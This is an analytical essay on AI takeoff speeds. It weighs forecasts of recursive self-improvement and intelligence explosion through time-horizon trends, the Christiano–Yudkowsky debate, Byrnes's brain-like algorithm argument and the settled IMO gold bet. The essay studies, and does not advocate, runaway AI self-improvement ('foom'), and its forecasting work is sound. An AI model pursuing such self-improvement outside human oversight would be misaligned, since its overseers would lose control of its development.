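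The team also pointed to METR's finding that the doubling time was 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against 7 months for 2019–2025. That could be the start of continued acceleration, a permanent move to a faster steady pace, or a temporary burst. METR had warned that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the faster pace lasted and a temporary burst now looks less likely. But this result fits one permanent change of pace just as well as it fits doubling times that keep getting shorter.

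Another argument was that a truly superhuman AI should be able to complete tasks of any length, so its horizon should be infinite. The team raised this argument but declined to endorse it. METR scores success in absolute terms, and if an AI is always somewhat more likely to fail at longer tasks, its success rate will eventually drop below 80 percent as tasks get longer.

A separate problem was that the model multiplied the whole pace of research by a factor that grew as AI improved. It did this for both curves, so even the one labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially. When titotal applied this factor to past years, it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. A model that adds a growing AI contribution to a roughly constant human one avoids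 this problem, because in earlier years the AI contribution shrinks toward zero while the human one remains.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the original model had important limitations and a few errors, but rejects most of the criticisms. Under Lifland's parameters, the median date moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the team corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. The team argued that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition plus a model is better. Lifland granted that the exact formula was fairly arbitrary, but found it more plausible than titotal's gentler curve if growth accelerates at all. He thought the case for acceleration was strongest at very long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day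 to ten-day tasks.

The formula looks strangest at these same long horizons. In the worked example, the accelerating curve goes from a horizon of 1,000 working years to 10,000 in under six weeks. It's hard to see how an AI system could change enough in that time unless the AI is by then doing the research itself, but the team had modelled that effect separately.

titotal seems right that the data could not justify this curve over a gentler one. The team is right that a steady exponential is also a choice, and that leaving the question alone doesn't make it go away. The 27-month shift in the median is a fair indication of how much rests on modelling decisions. Lifland was still discussing when time horizons go infinite in August 2026, in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026).

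### The feedback threshold

The most familiar reason to expect shorter doublings is the feedback loop that Good described, in which AI improves AI research. Suppose one unit of progress lets AI contribute a further k units, those lead to k² more, and so on. The total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad (k < 1).$$

With k = 0.5, an initial improvement ends up twice as large. With k = 0.9 it ends up ten times as large, and with k = 0.999 a thousand times. If k is 1 or more, the total improvement grows without limit.

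Yudkowsky used this kind of threshold to argue against Christiano's 2018 essay, in which Christiano wrote that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. In the commentary recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that continuous feedback loops don't work that way. In a nuclear pile, neutrons cause fissions that release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001, even though the two piles are almost identical.

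The point is correct, but the speed of growth depends on more than whether k passes the threshold. At k = 1.001, each round adds a tenth of a percent more than the one before, so the gain per round takes 693 rounds to double. Neutrons go through 693 rounds very quickly, but if a round of AI research took a month, 693 rounds would take 58 years. A fast takeoff requires either k well above 1 or very short rounds.

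The formula also partly supports Christiano's view. If k climbs slowly through 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, people will see research become two, five and then ten times as productive before any runaway growth begins. If one new system takes k from 0.5 to 1.5, nobody will see the stages in between. The same threshold is therefore compatible with either a gradual or a sudden takeoff, depending on how quickly the field crosses it.

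Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought put the threshold in a form that people can try to measure, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their returns parameter r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. To double the software once, then, the accumulated effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software twice as good also means twice as much research labour. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice the workforce does it, so

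$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes about 11 percent less time, nearly the same reduction as in the worked example. When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing down but continues indefinitely, unlike when k is below 1.

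Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the previous one, and at the top it takes about 40 percent less time. In their model, r also falls as software approaches its physical limits, so no quantity goes to infinity. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

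### Whether chips limit the loop

The calculation assumes that doubling research labour doubles research output. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for results, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster will still need a little over six months to finish it. Anyone who expects this bottleneck can accept that AI will automate research but deny that an explosion will follow before chip factories expand.

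People who expect a loop driven by software alone reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, and that better researchers waste fewer of them. This argument works best for ideas that can be tested in small models. If an idea's value is visible only at the largest scale, researchers still have to wait to test it.

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky briefly discussed how more hardware compares with better software in advancing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the world's hardware might bring powerful AI about three months closer. Christiano thought doubling computing power was worth roughly a year of software progress. He cited an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved in a bit over a year. He expected the computing power needed to build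 a self-improving AI to fall more slowly. Yudkowsky expected software to matter more and more as AGI came closer.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's models make few different predictions about what happens before the end, but they differ on how large the computing industry would become. Christiano expected hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI takes over its own improvement. Yudkowsky didn't usually imagine AI being let into the whole cycle of chip manufacturing before that point. He conceded that if it were, and no bottlenecks remained outside AI, chips would play a much larger part in the explosion than he normally assumed.

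### Christiano's crossover argument

Christiano argues that even if the loop eventually runs very fast, it should not start that way. In the discussion with Cotra, then a forecaster at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he gave roughly the following argument.

1. We can measure how well an AI performs the task of making further AI progress without human help, and this measure improves gradually.
2. Human researchers currently double the relevant abilities about once a year.
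3. AI takes over the work when its contribution overtakes the human contribution.

When AI's contribution first equals that of humans, AI working alone would need about a year for the next doubling, just as humans would. An AI that could do it much faster would have had a weaker predecessor that overtook humans first. Christiano therefore expected several one-year doublings, followed by doublings of six months, three months and so on as AI takes over.

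The six-month figure comes from adding the human and AI contributions. If humans produce one doubling a year and AI adds *a* times as much, the combined doubling time is 12/(1 + *a*) months. That is 10.7 months when AI contributes an eighth as much as humans, 8 months when it contributes half as much, 6 months when they contribute equally, and 2.4 months when AI contributes four times as much. The doubling time would therefore shorten noticeably before AI's contribution overtook that of humans.

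This version treats human and AI work as perfect substitutes. Christiano thought it more likely that they complement each other, so that humans and AI together outpace AI alone, and progress speeds up earlier and more gradually. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible combined perfect substitution with no physical effects from earlier systems. He thought it could be somewhat faster still if investment rose sharply near the end, as it did in Go when Google took over work that a few individuals had been doing. He considered this kind of scenario unlikely but coherent.

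The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that AI's contribution rises gradually. Suppose one model contributes 1 percent as much as humans, and the model that replaces it contributes 50 times as much as humans. The combined doubling time would drop from 12 months to about a week, and nobody would observe a point when AI and humans contributed equally. This is arithmetically possible, but Christiano rules it out because he expects people to notice and improve any ability that valuable long before it gets so strong.

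Yudkowsky accepts part of the argument. He agreed with Christiano that an AI that needs two hours to "foom" (their word for runaway self-improvement) must come after one that needs two years. They disagreed about whether the two-year AI would come more than two years earlier. If it didn't, the two-hour AI would finish first and the slower one would never matter.

Christiano pictured the time to foom falling steadily, perhaps by half each year. Cotra asked whether this meant that systems in 2021 already had an enormous but finite time to foom. Christiano thought that building an AI that could foom, however slowly, would be a big engineering project, which nobody was attempting because the result would be too slow to be useful. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 would not foom even if it could think for a billion times longer than a system thirty years later would need. Christiano agreed that GPT-3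 would just keep producing web pages, but thought that the minimum needed for self-improvement to make sense was probably not hard to reach.

Cotra then stated a crux that Christiano agreed was probably the main one. At some point the time to foom goes from infinite to finite. Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to a small number, while Christiano expects it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. The graph cannot be used to settle this beforehand, because it has no points until the drop has happened.

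### Doubts about the graph

Yudkowsky also doubted that there was one measurable quantity to graph. He asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any metric would capture the qualitative change that so many people felt they had seen. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular application, and pointed out that GPT-3 had cost about a hundred times as much as GPT-2. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had few applications because it was not quite complete, like a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations and is almost worthless. Christiano thought it had few because it was still very dumb. Neither description was obviously wrong in 2021, but they suggest different futures. An incomplete system may become valuable all at once when somebody adds the last piece, while a dumb one becomes more valuable as it gets smarter.

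Their argument about Go shows how much the choice of measure can matter even with good records. Christiano at first put DeepMind's jump at a few years of progress, then worked through the ratings more carefully, partly in "stones", a Go player's unit of skill. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked this unit afterwards to make history look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using it only as a label for a fixed difference in Elo rating, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he also raised his estimate. DeepMind's later system was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, against an earlier pace of about 200 points a year, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years. This was a concession, because it brought Yudkowsky's favourite example to the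 edge of what AI Impacts calls a discontinuity. Christiano still thought such jumps happen mainly in areas where few people work.

Yudkowsky's other example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 extrapolated the falling cost of computing. Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion operations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the computing curve but wrong about everything he inferred from it, because he had left out the algorithms needed to turn computing power into intelligence. Christiano pointed out that Moravec apparently forecast human-level AI for around 2030, which even on Yudkowsky's views would make him one of the most accurate people of his time. Both can be right, because Moravec's date looks good in retrospect but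 his graph contained nothing about how the machines would behave.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a gradual process can have an abrupt effect is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change must turn a chimpanzee-like mind into one that can build a nuclear reactor. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains were later able to build spaceships. Yudkowsky infers that a small improvement to some designs adds many abilities at once.

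Christiano answered in his 2018 essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the reasoning, evolution selects for fitness in the current environment, so intelligence increases only when it happens to help with that, not because of benefits it will bring later. Intelligence was therefore a neglected quality, the kind Christiano expects to change abruptly. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on usefulness, so they should find the easy gains early.

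Yudkowsky thought this reply explained too little. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he said it gives a reason why AI might go differently, then returns to smoothness as if that were the default. Showing that the cases differ doesn't show how design relates to ability when engineers do the optimising. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, also criticised Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He called the arguments speculative and reported only a small shift toward very fast takeoff as a result.

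In September 2021 the discussion turned to brain size. Yudkowsky asked why dinosaurs or elephants hadn't become highly intelligent first if intelligence were mainly a matter of more neurons. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and extra brain tissue is a smaller relative burden for a large animal. He concluded that hominids must have had better algorithms, which made a bigger brain worthwhile. Christiano replied that a large body needs a large brain to run it, and Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses than humans. Christiano thought chimpanzees and humans differed mainly in brain size, along with other changes of the kind that primates had already been undergoing. Brains were growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and he thought elephants might have become highly intelligent within perhaps 100 million years if primates had not done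 so first.

As a rough check, he also extended the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee's brain. This put the chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He thought this was about right, given some adaptation for culture. Yudkowsky thought it was plainly wrong, partly because most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered developmental damage and are not scaled-down versions of other people.

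Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky's points supported the idea that better algorithms arose somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not necessarily between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later step in the same way. He said natural selection is gradual enough that 95 percent of the improvements should already have been present in the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans. This weakens the analogy as evidence for one decisive invention. But an ape with most of the machinery still had very little of humans' impact, and Yudkowsky's argument depends mainly on that observation.

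The length of the transition also fits both readings. Yudkowsky imagined a gradualist 20,000 years ago who looked at the visible effects of hominids and pointed out that their handaxes were no match for a wasp's sting. Christiano said that the same observer would have seen brains changing quickly for millions of years, culture changing quickly for hundreds of thousands, and the whole process still accelerating, and so would have predicted something extraordinary within tens of thousands of years. That would have been a good forecast, but only if the observer extrapolated from brains and tools rather than from hominids' effect on the rest of nature, which was small until very late.

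Cotra finally suggested that, on Christiano's view, the major innovations arrive while intelligence is still low, as with small birds and early primates, and a long period of scaling and routine adjustment follows. Technology would follow the same pattern, with an innovation's first product being poor, like the Wright brothers' plane, and needing a lot of work. Christiano said this sounded vaguely right. Yudkowsky proposed that it would count against this view if systems based on GPT stopped improving and needed a new architecture to go much further. But Christiano thought that requiring *any* innovation was too low a bar, and Yudkowsky preferred not to say publicly which innovations would qualify. Without that list, neither of them can easily judge whether the test has been met.

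### An algorithm nobody is using yet

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends a version of the discontinuous view that doesn't depend on today's trends. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm at its core, that large language models don't use it, and that somebody will eventually discover it. He expects systems built on this algorithm to look irrelevant next to the products of the day until it works properly. Once it does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years. He also expects it to need much less computing power than language models do, so a shortage of chips would not slow it down.

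If Byrnes is right, the crossover argument extrapolates the wrong technology. Language models' time horizons and contribution to research can both grow smoothly while the decisive system remains a minor research project that isn't on either graph. This also answers the objection that companies optimise for usefulness, because they would have little reason to invest in a half-working version of the algorithm that was less useful than a mature language model.

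The obvious reply is Christiano's point that prototypes usually work badly and need years of engineering. Thirty person-years would be remarkably little for a technology that overtakes a whole industry. Byrnes can answer that the human brain shows a general learning algorithm is possible, but the brain alone doesn't show how much engineering a working copy would take. Evolution had a very long time to tune the brain, and each person then learns for decades.

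Language models may also come to do much of the world's AI research. A newcomer would then have to overtake a field moving several times faster than human researchers could move it. The new algorithm may arrive late, or the language models may discover it themselves. If they do, much of Christiano's gradual story happens first, and AI is already accelerating research and attracting enormous investment when Byrnes's sharp break comes.

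## How much a settled bet can show: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

A bet is informative only if the two sides give different probabilities, and we can calculate how informative it is. A bet on the first year of the two curves tabulated earlier would settle quickly, but we would learn almost nothing from it, because believers in either curve would give nearly the same odds. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they gave different probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Their bet settled in Yudkowsky's favour in July 2025.

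### Likelihood ratios and bits

Suppose one weather forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 20 percent. If it rains, the first forecaster gave four times as much probability to what happened. An onlooker should multiply her odds that the first forecaster is the reliable one by this factor of 4, called the likelihood ratio. If she started with odds of 1 to 3, thinking the second forecaster three times as likely to be the reliable one, her odds are now 4 to 3 in favor of the first.

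Ratios from independent questions multiply, so it is often easier to add their base-2 logarithms, which gives the evidence in bits. A ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits and 8 is three.

If both forecasters give rain a 70 percent chance, the likelihood ratio is 70/70 if it rains and 30/30 if it stays dry, which is zero bits of evidence either way. Likewise, if Christiano and Yudkowsky had both given 5 percent to some astonishing AI result and it had then happened, both would have had a lot to rethink, but the result would not have favoured either over the other.

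Before a question settles, we can work out how much evidence to expect from it. Say one view gives "yes" probability p and the other gives it q. If the first view's probability is correct, "yes" happens a fraction p of the time and yields log₂(p/q) bits in its favour. "No" happens the rest of the time and yields log₂((1−p)/(1−q)) bits, where a negative number counts for the other side. The average is

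$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so each side expects to gain from any question where they differ. If the second view is correct, its expected gain is given by the same formula with p and q swapped.

| First view | Second view | If yes | If no | Expected yield |
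|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 bit to the first | 0.01 bit to the second | about 0.005 bit |
| 16% | 8% | 1 bit to the first | 0.13 bit to the second | 0.04–0.05 bit |
| 12% | 4% | 1.6 bits to the first | 0.13 bit to the second | 0.06–0.08 bit |
| 75% | 25% | 1.6 bits to the first | 1.6 bits to the second | 0.8 bit |

When two forecasts are close, halving the difference between their probabilities cuts the expected evidence from a bet to roughly a quarter. Two people who both extrapolate straight lines in the near term should therefore expect to learn very little from betting, even where their forecasts differ slightly.

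### How the two men got to 8 and 16 percent

In November 2021 Christiano was publicly offering to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything in science or technology. Yudkowsky suggested that he might be more optimistic than Christiano about automated theorem-proving. Christiano initially thought the IMO grand challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was significantly more than five years away. He put the chance that it would be met in 2024 at about 1 percent.

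Another participant in the discussion had mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this too low and doubled it, putting his own forecast at 16 percent or more. When he pointed out how far apart this put them, Christiano reconsidered and moved to 2 percent for 2024 and less than 4 percent for the end of 2025. Christiano then looked at some recent problem sets. He had competed in 2008 and remembered gold as usually requiring five of the six problems, but four had been enough in quite a few years, so he raised his forecast to 8 percent.

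Christiano published the terms in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The grand challenge also required the developers to release the AI's code beforehand, but neither man cared about that requirement. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To prevent later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra.

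The bet was for what Christiano called epistemic credit, not money. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16 percent, and Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if he won. Christiano therefore asked him to name a higher number in advance, which would also give Christiano more credit if no AI won gold. If Yudkowsky had said 32 percent against Christiano's 8, an AI gold would have earned Yudkowsky two bits, and no AI gold would have earned Christiano about 0.44 bit. Yudkowsky named no higher number, and Christiano treated the forecast as a flat 16 percent, so that an AI gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit and no AI gold would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

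An onlooker who began at even odds between the two men would move to 67 to 33 in favor of Yudkowsky after a gold, or 52 to 48 in favor of Christiano after no gold. Both men thought no gold was much more likely, so the bet was expected to yield 0.05 bit of evidence if Yudkowsky's probability was right and 0.04 bit if Christiano's was. At that rate, it would take 60 to 74 independent bets of the same kind to yield an expected three bits, which is a likelihood ratio of 8.

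### Eight bets at 4 against 12 percent

Christiano knew that one bet like this was thin. During the 2021 exchange he worked out what a batch would do, supposing eight bets on which he gave 4 percent and Yudkowsky 12. If none of the eight events happens, the ratio in his favour is

$$\left(\frac{0.96}{0.88}\right)^{8} \approx 2.0.$$

If exactly one happens, the ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is

$$\frac{0.12}{0.04}\times\left(\frac{0.88}{0.96}\right)^{7} \approx 1.6,$$

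which Christiano rounded to 1.5. The table extends his calculation to the other outcomes.

| Events that happen | Chance if Christiano is right | Chance if Yudkowsky is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| 1 | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| 2 | 3.5% | 19% | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |
| 3 or more | 0.3% | 6% | about 20 for Yudkowsky |

Even eight bets might well mislead an onlooker. If Yudkowsky's probabilities are right, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of the predicted events happens and the onlooker moves toward Christiano's view. All eight bets together are expected to provide only about half a bit of information.

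The calculation also assumes that the eight bets are independent. Bets about AI progress probably wouldn't be, because a single good training method could produce several of the predicted advances at once. The real yield would then be lower, and a run of hits would be weaker evidence than the last row shows.

A single question on which one of them said 75 percent and the other 25 would be expected to provide more evidence than all eight of these together. Yudkowsky doubted they could find one. Apart from near-certainties, he had trouble naming anything he thought 75 percent likely within five years, let alone something Christiano would put at 25. Christiano also looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a bold prediction that something would not happen, but they found none that would settle in time.

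### July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the threshold for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs for the company.

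Two days later Google DeepMind reported the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini model, whose solutions the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. About 8 percent of contestants receive gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, tracked the bet and was to settle as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had won gold. The market had once been at about 85 percent but was at 45 percent just before the contest, so many traders did not expect the result. Christiano had posted detailed rules on the market's page beforehand. He would give no partial credit, would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would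 not let a company try a hundred systems and report the one that won. Five complete solutions at seven points each make 35, so most of these rules were not needed. A comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market settled as "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

The bet's deadline remained ambiguous for more than three years. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before the 2025 contest. Christiano said he would have given the looser version a 10 percent chance. The bet was so small that this change would have cut Yudkowsky's credit by about a third, from 1 bit to 0.68. The ambiguity did not affect the result, because both companies met the stricter condition.

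Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem also came out right, though it was closer than it looks. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, a combinatorics problem that neither system solved. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6, but took much longer than the contest allows. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3 instead, which AlphaProof did not solve. If Christiano had simply written "problem 6", his forecast would have held in 2024 only because AlphaProof exceeded the time limit.

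This success earns Christiano no credit against Yudkowsky, however, because a likelihood ratio requires a probability from both of them, and Yudkowsky never gave one for the hardest problem. If Yudkowsky had said 8 percent, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bit.

### From 30 to 50 percent on hard takeoff

Christiano had also written down in advance how he would change his mind. An AI gold medal might move him from 30 to 50 percent on a hard takeoff, and from 25 to 40 percent on transformative AI by 2040. The first change multiplies the odds by about 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1, and the second doubles them, from 1:3 to 2:3.

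But in the same post he wrote that he would learn little from gold about trend extrapolation, because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem-proving had been low. He also thought gold would be weak evidence on whether heavy investment comes before the most powerful AI, because theorem-proving has little economic impact. His gradualism rests mainly on these ideas. Why, then, would gold more than double the odds of a hard takeoff if it barely affected nearly all of them?

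His numbers are at least coherent. If he gave gold 8 percent overall, then moving from 30 to 50 percent implies

$$P(\text{gold}\mid\text{hard}) = \frac{0.08\times 0.5}{0.3}\approx 13\%, \qquad P(\text{gold}\mid\text{not hard}) = \frac{0.08\times 0.5}{0.7}\approx 6\%.$$

He would also have to move slightly the other way, to about 28 percent, if no AI won. None of this seems unreasonable, and 13 percent is close to Yudkowsky's 16.

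Part of the shift could come through the date. Gold is evidence that powerful AI will arrive sooner, and Christiano had said in 2021 that a very early arrival would make a jump more likely. But on his own figures, the date can't explain the whole update. If gold were evidence only about the date, and every arrival before 2040 were a hard takeoff (an extreme assumption), his 40 percent for transformative AI by 2040 would contribute 40 points. Hard takeoffs originally made up 5 of the 75 points for a later arrival, and the same share of the remaining 60 points would add 4, for a total of 44 percent. With a realistic overlap between early arrival and hard takeoff, the total would be much lower.

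The rest has to come from his own stated reason. He wrote that gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on a "slow march of smooth ML scaling". If a formidable ability can appear within a few years once a large laboratory decides to work on it, perhaps the ability to automate AI research can too. This is compatible with his list, because an abrupt gain in a neglected field is not direct evidence about crowded ones. But Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system may well come from a neglected part of the field, so evidence about neglected fields does bear on takeoff.

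Even so, 2.3 looks too high to me. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff mainly because AI research will be crowded by the time it matters, and he had said that gold would not test what happens in crowded fields. For the ratio to reach 2.3, he would have to think it quite likely that the decisive work happens somewhere uncrowded, which is the point he disputes. A ratio of 1.2 would have taken him from 30 to 34 percent. He did qualify the 50 percent with "maybe," and he said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened.

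### How the medal was won

Gold did not come from a sudden effort in a neglected field. Christiano's main worry had been that a conventional theorem-prover would get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. A former juror for the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar competition, explained in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* how this could happen. He wrote that software could already solve most geometry problems once someone had turned them into equations, and that specialised solvers could handle many other standard types. A program that could do this and also solve the easiest combinatorics problem might sometimes win gold. He thought a program could have scored 35 points in the 2015 contest with no hope of solving the really hard problem.

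The winners in 2025 were two general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, built by two of the best-funded laboratories in the world. By then AI reasoning was a crowded field, with a great deal of money going into it. In 2022, Christiano thought theorem-proving was not crowded in this sense.

Some details fit the gradual view because they suggest that no single project was pulling ahead of the rest. Google DeepMind and OpenAI used somewhat different methods and reached the same score in the same week. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs that a computer can check. An academic claimed to have got gold-level results from a Gemini model that was already public, just by organising its work differently, although nobody had independently verified this.

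Alexander Wei of OpenAI also placed the result on something like a trend. The benchmarks that AI had mastered in turn took strong human solvers about 0.1, 1, 10 and now, with the Olympiad, 100 minutes per problem. METR's curve for software tasks gave roughly the same length for mid-2025. Yudkowsky could fairly object that Wei chose his four points after the fact, though METR had published its curve before the contest.

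Other details fit Yudkowsky's view better. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers said the result had surprised even many of their colleagues. They credited it to new general-purpose techniques, and one of them said the work began with a research idea that few people had believed in. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalled that he had once thought gold in 2025 really unlikely. An unpopular idea that improves many abilities at once is the sort of advance Yudkowsky expects. But OpenAI's researchers have an interest in making their method sound new, and a rival with its own approach scored the same.

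These details are more informative about takeoff than the medal is. But neither man gave probabilities for any of them, so nobody can calculate how many bits of evidence they provide without inventing the forecasts afterwards.

### Two quick guesses

When he first posted the bet, Christiano suggested that someone who had given the two men equal weight as forecasters should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if Christiano won. A commenter found this far too strong, since neither had spent much effort on the question, and proposed factors more like 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really want to compare the two men's models of AI.

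The bet's evidence about takeoff depends on the probability of gold if the continuous view is true and the probability of gold if the discontinuous view is true. Christiano's 8 percent and Yudkowsky's 16 percent approximate these only to the extent that the two men based them on their views of takeoff. Suppose most of the gap came from their hunches about Olympiad problems, and the two views alone imply 11 and 13 percent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and the result provides about a quarter of a bit of evidence.

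The history of the numbers supports this objection. Christiano went from under 4 percent to 8 percent within a week without learning anything new about AI. If Yudkowsky had held him to the first figure, a gold medal would have been worth two bits of evidence or more, and looking up some old medal thresholds removed at least half of that. Yudkowsky got his 16 percent by doubling a Metaculus forecast. Christiano called his own estimate a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He also pointed to a selection effect, since Yudkowsky had picked the item on which he disagreed most, which is where Christiano was most likely to have made a mistake.

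One commenter put the chance of gold at 30 percent and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the rules of the bet, this person beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bit, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would also have put the chance above 16 percent. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. If most of the field would have taken Yudkowsky's side, his win is only weak evidence for what was distinctive in his view.

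The forecast also depended on how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not just on guesses about exam papers. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He said this was the main factor, more than his biases about the problems. He had underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics, by about as much as the lost bet suggests. Someone can make that mistake and still be right about the shape of takeoff.

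### An unhelpful exam

The questions on the 2025 exam weakened the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. On his scale, 5 is very easy by Olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". A normal exam has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other exam had included five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had been rated 50.

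AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. In May, Google had announced that Gemini Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the gold medals placed AI somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, where people following the field already thought it was. On this account, AI had improved in reliability. Each system submitted one answer per problem, and all five proofs had no gaps.

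Epoch AI's Greg Burnham also had trouble with the wording of his forecast. Before the contest, he gave an AlphaProof-like system a 70 percent chance of gold, but gave a language model only a 5 percent chance of either producing a truly creative solution or solving problem 3 or 6, normally the two hardest. Language models then solved problem 3, which was unusually easy that year. Taken literally, his forecast had given this outcome at most a 5 percent chance, but he did not consider it very surprising.

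Some readers of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* said the medal shouldn't have changed the views of anyone who had been paying attention. Others replied that the market had been at around 40 percent, so many people who were paying attention had evidently been unsure.

Burnham's argument is about what people learned between June and July, but Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, three years before AI reached silver-medal performance. An easy paper in the final year does not explain away four years of faster progress than Christiano expected. It does make the medal a poor measure of that progress. If the paper had included the usual two hard problems, the same systems might have solved only four problems, and Christiano might have won the bet. He had set the threshold at gold himself, saying in advance that a silver or bronze would not change his mind and should earn Yudkowsky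 nothing.

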